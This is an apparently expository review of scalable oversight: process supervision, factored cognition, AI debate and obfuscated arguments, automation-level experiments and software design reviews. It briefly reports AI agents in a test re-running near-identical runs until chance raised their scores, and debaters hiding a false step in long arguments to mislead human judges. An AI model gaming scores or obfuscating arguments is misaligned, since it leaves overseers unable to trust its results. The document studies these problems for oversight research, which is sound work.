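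Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought generalised the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Developers can supervise outcomes, by training a system on how well its final results score, or process, by asking whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers could not launch a hundred James Webb Space Telescopes and keep the design that worked, so they relied on process, trusting the telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

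Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising the process rather than the outcome. First, the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to learn from. Second, a system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise the measure without succeeding. Agents in Epoch AI's research test did something similar when they repeated near-identical runs until chance improved their scores. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on outcomes almost always gives better results on any single metric, and that the history of machine learning mostly supports it.

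Approving a method before implementation is a form of process supervision, since the person judges the approach before seeing the result. The person may therefore approve a bad method, such as the national survey comparison, that looks wrong only once the result is in. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most practical systems to combine process supervision with outcome supervision, which judges results. The analyst should probably do the same, by approving the method and then checking the number carefully.

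### Pieces and levels

Factored cognition divides work into pieces, whereas separating method choice from implementation divides it by level. A factored version of the wage question would have one worker find the trainees' average earnings, another find the surveyed men's, and someone above them subtract. Each worker would make small decisions about both method (what exactly to count) and implementation (how to compute it). Dividing the same work by level would have one party choose the comparison group and another write all the code. The person who chooses the comparison group sees the whole problem but few of its details, while a worker in the factored version sees all the details of one fragment. Evidence about how well people or models work on isolated fragments therefore has little direct bearing on a person who settles the method and hands over the rest.

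Deciding how to split a problem into parts also means choosing a method. The sub-questions about Scooby Doo are steps in one method, comparing the size of the animal with the size of the pouch. Asking whether any episode of the cartoon shows Scooby Doo in a pouch would have been a different method.

Ought made the split between method and implementation explicit in the 2018 talk. Within the tree of questions, a worker with a hard problem can first ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then, as a second sub-question, ask for the result of carrying out that approach. Ought called this kind of reasoning in some ways the most important of its examples, because workers' direct choices of how to divide a problem will not be good enough for very hard problems. A larger budget for the first question can lead to a radically different approach. Workers can also go up another level and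 ask how to search for approaches.

It then matters a great deal who divides the task and who checks the division. In Ought's trees, a person with a few minutes divides the task. Stuhlmüller and Byun say that the system's designer or the system itself can do this, and that the second option scales better. But if the AI decides how to divide the problem, it has chosen the method, and people who check the parts are checking the implementation. They could confirm both averages and the subtraction in the wage tree without asking whether national survey respondents were the right people to compare with.

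### Tests of divided work

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview of the organisation's projects, describes a relay for programmers. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor before a new player took over.

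The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so dividing the work probably made them much less efficient. This comparison is rough because players spread their time unevenly, and 15 of the problems never got more than five turns. Ought also didn't test a matched group of people working alone, and players might have improved with practice. The relay tested only part of factored cognition, since the players worked in sequence and could read everything that came before.

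In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one wrong line of code remained to the end because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player later recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the whole problem. On other problems, the same player spent an entire turn reading notes. By this player's account, handovers worked when someone had already chosen the method and left a piece of it to implement. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that where people divide the work matters more than how small the pieces are.

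In 2021 researchers at OpenAI split the task of summarising whole books into a tree of smaller tasks. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. This let people judge a passage's summary without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about one book in twenty, but many read more like lists of events than accounts of a story. The researchers fixed the procedure for dividing the books in advance, so the experiment tested how well a model and its supervisors could work within a given division, but not whether either could choose a good one.

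#### The price of isolation

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of answering sub-questions in isolation. They tested a model of the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. The model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, wrote and answered sub-questions in one continuous context, or answered each sub-question in isolation, as in the Scooby Doo tree.

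They mainly studied faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer. If it isn't, a person who checks the written steps learns little. In one test, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed, since errors should affect the answer if the model relies on its reasoning. In another, they added misleading hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, and measured how much accuracy fell.

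| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after inserted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without any reasoning. Ordinary reasoning raised that score by 6.3 points, but answering sub-questions in isolation raised it by only 2.1. Isolation therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, which is two-thirds of the gain. On elementary science questions, the isolated version did slightly worse than no reasoning.

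In return, the model relied much more on what it had written and was much harder to mislead. The protection came from answering each sub-question in a separate context. When the model wrote sub-questions but kept everything in one context, hints reduced its accuracy more than they did with ordinary reasoning. A copy of the model that only has to state the size of a Great Dane never sees the user's guess about the kangaroo. An analyst who writes "I suspect the programme failed" at the top of a request is giving a similar hint, and an agent that chooses the comparison group in the same conversation might lean towards one that confirms the suspicion. Current models may handle hints better or worse than this one did, so the direction of the trade-off is more informative than its size.

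Splitting a problem into steps improves accuracy more when the model can't solve the whole problem at once. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. When it answered directly, the model got 15% right at one level of nesting and under 2% at three levels. Working in steps raised those figures to 66% and 17%. Accuracy still fell steeply with deeper nesting because errors again compounded across the steps.

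### Asking a non-expert many small questions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating method from implementation, because its system has the user settle what to build before an AI builds it. The user starts with one line, such as a request for a recipe-sharing platform. The AI draws up a tree of topics under five headings, including core functions, business rules and user experience design. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to pick or rank a few options, though the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The AI summarises the user's preferences, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and moves on to the next branch. After the last branch, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

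To test this, Zhou and colleagues took 37 real websites and had a language model write a requirements document for each. That document stood for what the user secretly wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user with the document in hand. The score was the share of its requirements that appeared in the new document:

| Model being steered | Coding agent, no questions | Free-form chat | Tree of questions |
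|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 54%, which is Gemini's gain over free-form chat. But chat was a weak baseline: for Gemini and Claude, it scored lower than a coding agent that asked no questions. Compared with that agent, the tree improved the score by 19% for Gemini, under 4% for Claude, and 39% for GPT-5.

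The websites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from the documents also improved, with the share of requirements met rising from 0.34 without questions to 0.66 with the tree. Most of the improvement seems to have come from carrying earlier answers forward. In a test on core functions, multiple-choice questions alone improved the score by 4.7%, and also updating the tree raised the improvement to 11.7%.

The weak point is the simulated user, which had a complete description of the website it was supposed to want, whereas real people often find out what they want by looking at the options. Only one real non-expert took part, working on ten cases with requirements that the researchers supplied. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about people with their own projects.

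The tree also deals mostly with goals. The researchers kept low-level technical detail out of the requirements to suit a non-expert. A similar tree for the wage question could ask a government official to choose between hourly pay and yearly earnings, or between the effect on participants and the effect on everyone. If it asked the official to choose a comparison group, the official would probably have to answer "don't know", and the AI would then choose the method. Small questions make it easier for people to state preferences they already have, but don't give them expertise they lack.

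The AI draws the tree that breaks up the task, and the user never approves it as a whole. A "don't care" answer signals that a question was not worth asking. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to provoke fewer such answers, and its average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. But the user has no comparable way to report that a question is missing. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding as it accumulates preferences, so that errors in the choice of goal would compound.

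### When every part looks sound

All of these schemes assume that if the whole is wrong, somebody can find the faulty part. Barnes and Christiano give reasons to doubt this in *Debate update* (2020), which studies debate, a form of oversight in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to decide. Barnes and Christiano tested this with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was extremely hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

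Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and supports this by claiming that it has none below some value X and none above it. At least one of those smaller claims must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which, because working that out would go a long way towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones. Almost every claim about a small range is true, so the judge could check a great many without finding a false one.

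In this case a judge could learn to distrust the whole style of argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore put more weight on the physics questions in their experiments, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones. Their method was to pick a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argue that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeat. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

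Suppose an argument contains 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and the judge checks ten at random. The judge finds the false one 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten true claims, as they would with an honest argument of the same length. The honest debater can't rely on giving a shorter argument, because a correct argument may also be long and depend on every step.

The error in the wage example is much less troublesome than one in an obfuscated argument, since any experienced evaluator could point to it. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the error, not even the one who built the argument. Ordinary reviewers can also fail to find an error because they lack time, as the relay players did with one bad line of code.

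In the factoring example, both debaters know that the argument is wrong because a separate test of the whole number shows it. Imbens and Xu's check on earnings before the programme likewise shows that something is wrong with the survey comparison, even if nobody has worked out what. A person who reviews a plan line by line should still ask for tests like these on the finished result.

### An answer for some arguments

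*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into sub-claims. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and states whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the small claim that remains. The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover stated and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

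Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither AI knows which. Under the old rules, the estimator had to name the false one and would usually have failed. Now it can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and still rate the whole argument as wrong. Whichever sub-claim the prover points to, the estimate is roughly right, so the prover has little to gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, using not too much more computation than the prover.

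The honest prover has a harder time under these rules, because an estimator can attack a correct argument by doubting many parts of it slightly. The proof that honesty pays therefore needs two conditions. The prover must be able to answer its own sub-claims correctly, and it must have a stable way of dividing the problem. Stability means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

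$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

for some reasonably small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies before the majority disappeared, which makes $\rho$ equal to 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a $\rho$ of 10, because the small chances of error add up.

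The difference grows quickly with the depth of the debate, $d$, because the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. At a depth of three, the guaranteed minimum is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. A reward that small is a poor training signal. When no stable division exists, the procedure rejects the argument even if it is correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

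An analysis built on one comparison group is unstable in this way, because if the choice of group is wrong, the conclusion is too. The analyst could add a second comparison group as separate evidence. But the two national surveys in the wage example both gave large losses for the same reason, so their agreement added very little evidence. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, lists as an open question whether human judges can tell when pieces of evidence are really independent. In a discussion below the account, Irving adds that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could hide things from it.

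The first version of the reply contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. Beth Barnes admired the mathematics, but she replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. When she and Christiano described the original problem, the difficulty she raised was how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a procedure that rejects both does not solve it.

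Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, but the models settled into degenerate strategies instead of truthful ones. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can reach, and argue that small scale does not fully explain the failure. Their experiment makes the claim about scale hard to accept, because the models had only about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Whether the procedure is useful in practice remains an open question.

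### Insight that does not divide

A different objection is that some thinking fails when people break it into parts, even if everyone is honest. Ought raised this objection in 2018 and planned to look for problems that would show this failure. For example, people give up on a puzzle and see the answer in the shower the next day. A reader halfway through a mathematics textbook solves a problem with concepts built up over hundreds of pages, and it is not obvious how strangers with 15 minutes each could do the same. Fact-checkers adjust a general sense of what is plausible and may struggle to put their reasons into words.

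Barnes and Christiano came to a similar view through their debates. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their concepts are more compact than the layperson's, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. An evaluator who has seen many survey comparisons fail may immediately distrust the next one. A review process that accepts only objections with a written justification may reject some of the best ones.

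Isolating workers can also hide a problem that is visible only when two facts are compared. In a factored version of the wage analysis, one worker correctly reports the trainees' low earnings before the programme, and another correctly reports the surveyed men's much higher ones. Neither has any reason to worry. The person who asked for both figures would see the problem at once, but would probably have asked for them only if they already suspected it. An analyst doing the whole job alone might well have noticed the gap by accident.

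Dividing the work by level avoids some of this loss, since the analyst keeps the whole question in view and a single agent handles all the data. But the agent then finds the gap while writing the code, and the analyst learns of it only if the agent stops to report it.

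## Experiments on automation: automating the choice versus automating the action

Psychologists and engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines long before language models, often in cockpits and control rooms. Researchers traditionally gave each task either to the person or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and later became interested in intermediate arrangements that keep the person involved. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed what became one of the best-known models of these arrangements. It divides what a machine can take over into four stages, shown here for a pilot flying into ice and for the wage question:

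| Stage | Ice on an aircraft | The wage question |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detect signs of ice | Load the earnings records and surveys |
| Analysing information | Work out whether the ice is on the wing or the tailplane | Compare the trainees' backgrounds with those of other groups |
| Selecting a decision | Choose how to respond | Choose a comparison group and a statistical model |
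| Implementing an action | Move the controls | Write and run the code |

The model's last two stages are equivalent to method choice and implementation. It has no stage for choosing the goal, because in a cockpit the goal of keeping the aircraft in the air is already set.

Each stage can also be automated more or less fully. At the selection stage, a machine might offer a list of options, pick one and act unless the person vetoes it, or decide alone. Plan mode is towards the high end, because the AI selects a method and the person only has to confirm it.

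In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had one of two aids for dealing with icing. One identified the type of icing and left the response to the pilot, while the other also recommended a response. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance suffered more with the aid that recommended a response.

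### Eighteen experiments pooled

Other experiments gave mixed results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with another researcher. It pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA), where a higher degree means the machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

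Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. It ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, and counted two results as tied if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower result) to +1 (always with a higher one), and averaged it across experiments:

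| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Awareness of the situation here means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The measure also counted mistakes that suggest poor awareness, such as following wrong advice. The first two results support the trade-off fairly well. The other two are weaker, and in two of the experiments awareness improved with more automation.

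The most relevant result for separating choice from implementation comes from six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected or carried out a decision. In these experiments, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The explanation suggested in the meta-analysis is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation, and so are readier to take over.

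The meta-analysis supports leaving the choice of method to a person less strongly than it first appears to. It recommends keeping people involved in implementation as well as selection when they may have to take over, but the split usually gives all of the implementation to the machine.

### A closer look at the boundary

The −0.90 also rests on very little data, since only two of the six experiments contributed a result for performance after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, and one of them, the first experiment in the 2012 paper, shows where the loss occurred.

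Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the student had to work out which of nine possible malfunctions had occurred, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand while the repair took place. One group of 14 worked without help. Each of the other groups had a different aid:

- The first aid displayed a diagnosis.
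- The second displayed a diagnosis and a list of actions, which the student then carried out.
- The third displayed the same diagnosis and list, and carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them.

The third aid is a close precursor of plan mode. Students using it identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aids, and kept the oxygen level in range more of the time.

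In the last part of the experiment, the researchers took the aids away. Students who had used either of the first two aids controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, while those who had used the third did slightly worse. Having the machine recommend actions caused no measurable loss in performance unless it also carried them out, probably because students who used the third aid had not been practising.

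The meta-analysis gives this experiment a tau of −0.82, which follows from the ranks. The three aids form three pairs. The first two aids tie on performance, and the third aid, with the most automation, does worse than each of them. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of pairs that go against the trend from the number that fit it, then adjusts for ties:

$$\tau = \frac{0-2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx -0.82$$

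So in this experiment, part of the drop that the meta-analysis places between analysis and selection occurred between selection and implementation instead. Someone who has an AI agent write all the code will probably be unable to write it when the agent gets stuck, even if they choose the methods themselves.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

After the aids had been right 18 times in a row, the researchers made them display a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

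With the first aid, 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% with the second and 36% with the third. These differences were not statistically significant. Students who still had to choose the actions themselves were about as easily misled as those who only had to confirm a plan. With groups of 14, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and wrong advice did hurt the pilots in the icing experiment more when it included a recommendation. Still, choosing the response protects people little if they base the choice on a wrong analysis. If an agent wrongly reports that the men in the national survey closely resemble the trainees, an analyst may freely choose them as the comparison group and get a badly wrong answer.

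Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down and looked longer at each reading, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in, and that others take it in but discount it. A record showing that a reviewer opened every part of a plan would not show whether the reviewer had missed or discounted evidence against it.

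The aids were still worth having. When they were right, students with an aid identified nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group, a gain of 9 percentage points. When they were wrong, at most 57% of the aided students got the answer right, compared with 93% of the unaided group, a loss of at least 36 points. On these figures, an aid stops being useful once it is wrong more than about one time in five:

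$$\frac{9}{9+36} = 0.2$$

This estimate is rough because students would probably have trusted the aid less if it had failed that often. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be a poor assumption in an aircraft.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was worse in one of the four, no different in two, and better in the icing experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the pooled results might predict how students perform simple laboratory tasks after a few hours of training, but not how professionals work in complex settings.

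Their comparison lists only the improvement in routine performance from the icing experiment. It omits that, in the same realistic simulator study, wrong advice hurt the airline pilots' performance more when the aid recommended a response. This result supports the trade-off and is one of the few pieces of evidence from professionals on the boundary between analysis and selection.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can use a single scale of automation. They quote a report in which the American aviation regulator found that several airlines had adopted and then dropped rigid definitions of automation levels. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that did not fit a single scale. AI tools have the same problem, since a user can review a plan closely and then let every command run unchecked, or do the reverse.

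Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) followed this up in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

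Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most convincing objection is that the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the system that guided the operators through the procedures kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve, but the experiment shows little about what happens when the aid itself is wrong. In the wage example, the equivalent would be testing whether a reliable AI helps an analyst find a damaged data file, when the worry is that the AI will recommend the wrong comparison group.

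They also object that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

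These objections greatly weaken the experiment as a refutation, but they do not provide the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis had too few experiments in realistic settings and call the question open. Among people who supervise AI agents, an analyst who has evaluated many training programmes has something in common with the licensed operators, while one approving an unfamiliar econometric method is probably closer to the students.

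### From repair menus to open-ended methods

The breakdown results apply least directly to language models. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the machine stopped and a person had to take over. An AI agent can also stop, but an agent that keeps going with a bad method is more worrying. The experiments on wrong advice are closer to this case, and they give mixed evidence on whether making the choice themselves protects people.

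Even in those experiments, people had advantages that someone reviewing an AI's method usually lacks. The students in Berlin had nine malfunctions to consider and could rule out a wrong diagnosis by opening a few readings and sometimes running a test or two. They had passed an exam on the procedures, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid. More than four in ten still accepted the wrong diagnosis. An analyst reviewing a plan to "compare the trainees with men in the national survey" has no complete list of alternatives, and the best one may not appear in the plan. The analyst does have more time, though. The students were also doing two other tasks while an alarm was on, whereas a plan can usually be reviewed later.

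An aid in the capsule also gave no reasons for its diagnosis. A language model usually explains why its method is suitable, and the explanation could help a reviewer spot a bad assumption or make it sound reasonable. The automation experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, so the evidence on deference has to come from experiments with AI-written plans.

Feedback may be the largest difference. In the capsule, the warning light turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one. An analyst who approves a bad comparison group may publish the result without learning that it was wrong, and so approach the next plan with more confidence. In the second experiment in the 2012 paper, seeing an aid fail affected people more than a run of successes did. In earlier work by the same group, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without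 proper checks. Including some plans with known faults in people's training might therefore help, since they would see the AI fail before they have to rely on it.

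## Design reviews in software engineering

Software engineers have spent decades reviewing open-ended proposals for work that nobody has done yet, which are more like an AI's plan than the nine possible malfunctions that students chose from in the space-capsule experiments. An engineering-design chapter from Northwestern University defines a design review as a scheduled, systematic evaluation of a design by knowledgeable people, particularly other designers. In software, the designers write down how they intend to build a program, named reviewers look for problems, and the designers resolve those problems before anyone starts coding. The reviewers, who could usually have produced a design themselves, therefore check the method before it is implemented.

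### Fagan's inspections

Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out a formal procedure in 1976, based on projects at IBM and elsewhere. An inspection team has four members: the designer, the programmer who will write the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the design alone. At the meeting, one member, usually the programmer, explains how they will implement the design, covering every branch of the logic at least once. The others raise questions until the team recognises an error, and the moderator writes it down. The designer then fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again. A second inspection covers the code before anyone tests it.

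In one IBM case, the design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers used both inspections to find 82% of the errors in a program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, compared with 8 in early testing and none in acceptance testing or the first six months of use.

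These figures combine the two inspections, so they don't show how many errors the teams caught before coding. Fagan estimated the time saved by each inspection separately. In a sample from a large operating system, inspecting the design saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time per thousand lines of code, and inspecting the code saved 51. A third inspection, which checked the testing of individual units, took 20 hours more than it saved. Fagan warned that IBM's results were not representative of every situation.

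The inspectors looked only for errors, which Fagan defined as anything that would cause a malfunction or prevent the expected or specified results. They were not to redesign the program or weigh alternative designs. NJIT's course slides, *Design Reviews*, have the same rule: "A review is not a design meeting". An inspection could therefore pass a wage analysis that compares the trainees with men in a national survey, if the specification called for that comparison and the design carried it out correctly. To catch the wrong comparison group, the reviewers would also have to question the specification.

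### How much more a late fix costs

According to Fagan, correcting an error at these early stages is 10 to 100 times less expensive than in the last half of the process. In a later history of inspections, Fagan traces his concern with rework to his early career in hardware, where an error in a chip meant scrapping the faulty pieces, fixing the design and running the whole batch again.

Claims that defects cost many times more to fix late than early still circulate. *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, an article for practitioners, reports that an unnamed German company paid 14.5 times as much to fix a defect caught in testing as one caught by inspection, and 68 times as much when a customer found it. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the data behind such claims. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book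 *Software Engineering Economics* or to related works. Boehm had based his curve of rising repair costs on four sources from the 1970s, including Fagan's paper, and none of them had published the underlying data points. Menzies and colleagues also examined a later table of nine supposed studies of the effect. Four of its entries were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and only Boehm's used real project data.

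Some of the older figures showed a much smaller increase. Boehm found a flatter curve for small projects, and certain non-critical defects at a NASA centre took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

For a test of their own, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and web applications. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and half of the teams had six members or fewer. Developers logged their working time in minutes, along with the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers then divided the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test session, by the number of defects removed in it:

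$$\text{time to fix} = \frac{\text{working time on the task}}{\text{defects removed in the task}}$$

This measure includes the work of finding a defect as well as the work of repairing it. The medians, in minutes, were:

| When the team removed the defect | Defects from requirements | Defects from design |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | |
| Design review | 10 | 11 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 8 |
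| Code inspection | 13 | 9 |
| Unit test | 10 | 11 |
| Integration test | 33 | 17 |
| System test | 24 | 13 |

Defects took longest to fix in integration testing, when developers combine their separate pieces of code. The largest increase in repair time over the earliest phase was threefold, far short of tenfold, for planning errors that remained until unit testing. Only that increase passed the researchers' statistical test.

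These results are strong evidence against a general rule that late fixes take ten or a hundred times as much work, but weaker evidence that delay makes no difference. Fix times varied so much that the test could have missed a real doubling in the time needed. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method with a lot of planning and inspection, and they removed 44% of their defects before coding. The design errors that remained may have been easy to fix late. The records also stop at delivery, so they leave out the errors that customers found.

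Most of these defects were also much smaller than a wrong choice of method. About a quarter were documentation mistakes, and a typical fix took around ten minutes. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old rule may still hold for a system's basic architecture, where a bad early decision may take too much work to change.

An AI agent makes some late fixes even easier. If the analyst in the wage example notices the bad comparison group after the agent has drafted the memo, the agent can probably switch to the randomised controls and redo everything within minutes. But if the government has already closed the programme because of the memo, a new analysis won't repair the damage. Saving rework is therefore a fairly weak reason to review the method first when an agent does the implementation. The better reason is that nobody may notice the error until someone has acted on the result.

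### Making reviewers use the design

A scheduled review with named reviewers can still be superficial. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how conventional reviews usually went. The reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software development, received a mass of documents three or four weeks in advance and could often read very little of it. The designers then presented the design at a large meeting where no reviewer had clear responsibility for any part of it. Reviewers who had not understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing, and the designers could not tell them from reviewers who had studied it and found no fault.

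Parnas and Weiss had the designers question the reviewers instead. They developed the technique at the US Naval Research Laboratory, on a project to rebuild the flight software of the A-7E aircraft. One function in that software, INMODE, takes the name of a mode and reports whether the system is in it. The design documents listed the assumptions behind each part of the software. Two of the assumptions behind INMODE were that the software can always determine whether the system is in a particular mode, and that mode changes can be treated as instantaneous.

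For each function, reviewers had to answer questions such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer, a reviewer had to find the relevant assumptions and compare them with the function's description. If the designers had left out the assumption about instantaneous changes, this comparison should have led the reviewer to ask what INMODE reports while the system is between two modes. Parnas and Weiss deliberately did not ask whether any assumption justified the function, because a reviewer could too easily say yes.

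They also matched the questions to what each reviewer knew. Experts on the aircraft's devices, who did not have to be programmers, judged whether the assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced a device with a newer one. Programmers checked whether the assumptions were enough to write software that used the device. Reviewers then met the designers individually or in small groups and might have to defend their answers. A few people also reviewed the design as a whole, in case the designers had forgotten to ask about something.

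In the wage example, an analyst can answer "Is this comparison group suitable?" without opening the data. A better question would be "Which figures show that the surveyed men earned about as much as the trainees before the programme?" An analyst who looked for those figures would find that the surveyed men had earned far more. But whoever writes that question must already know that earlier earnings matter. An agent that overlooked them when writing the plan probably wouldn't ask about them, so an analyst should not rely only on that agent's questions.

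Parnas and Weiss report that active reviews found many more errors than conventional ones would have. However, they invented the technique, and their 1985 report includes no error counts or controlled comparison. Their explanation of why passive reviews fail is convincing, and researchers have since tested prompts similar to those in active reviews on people reading AI-written plans.

### Designs that change during the work

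All these reviews assume that the designers can finish a design before implementation begins. Swartout and Balzer denied this in 1982, arguing that specification and implementation are inevitably intertwined because implementation can force a change in the specification or suggest an improvement.

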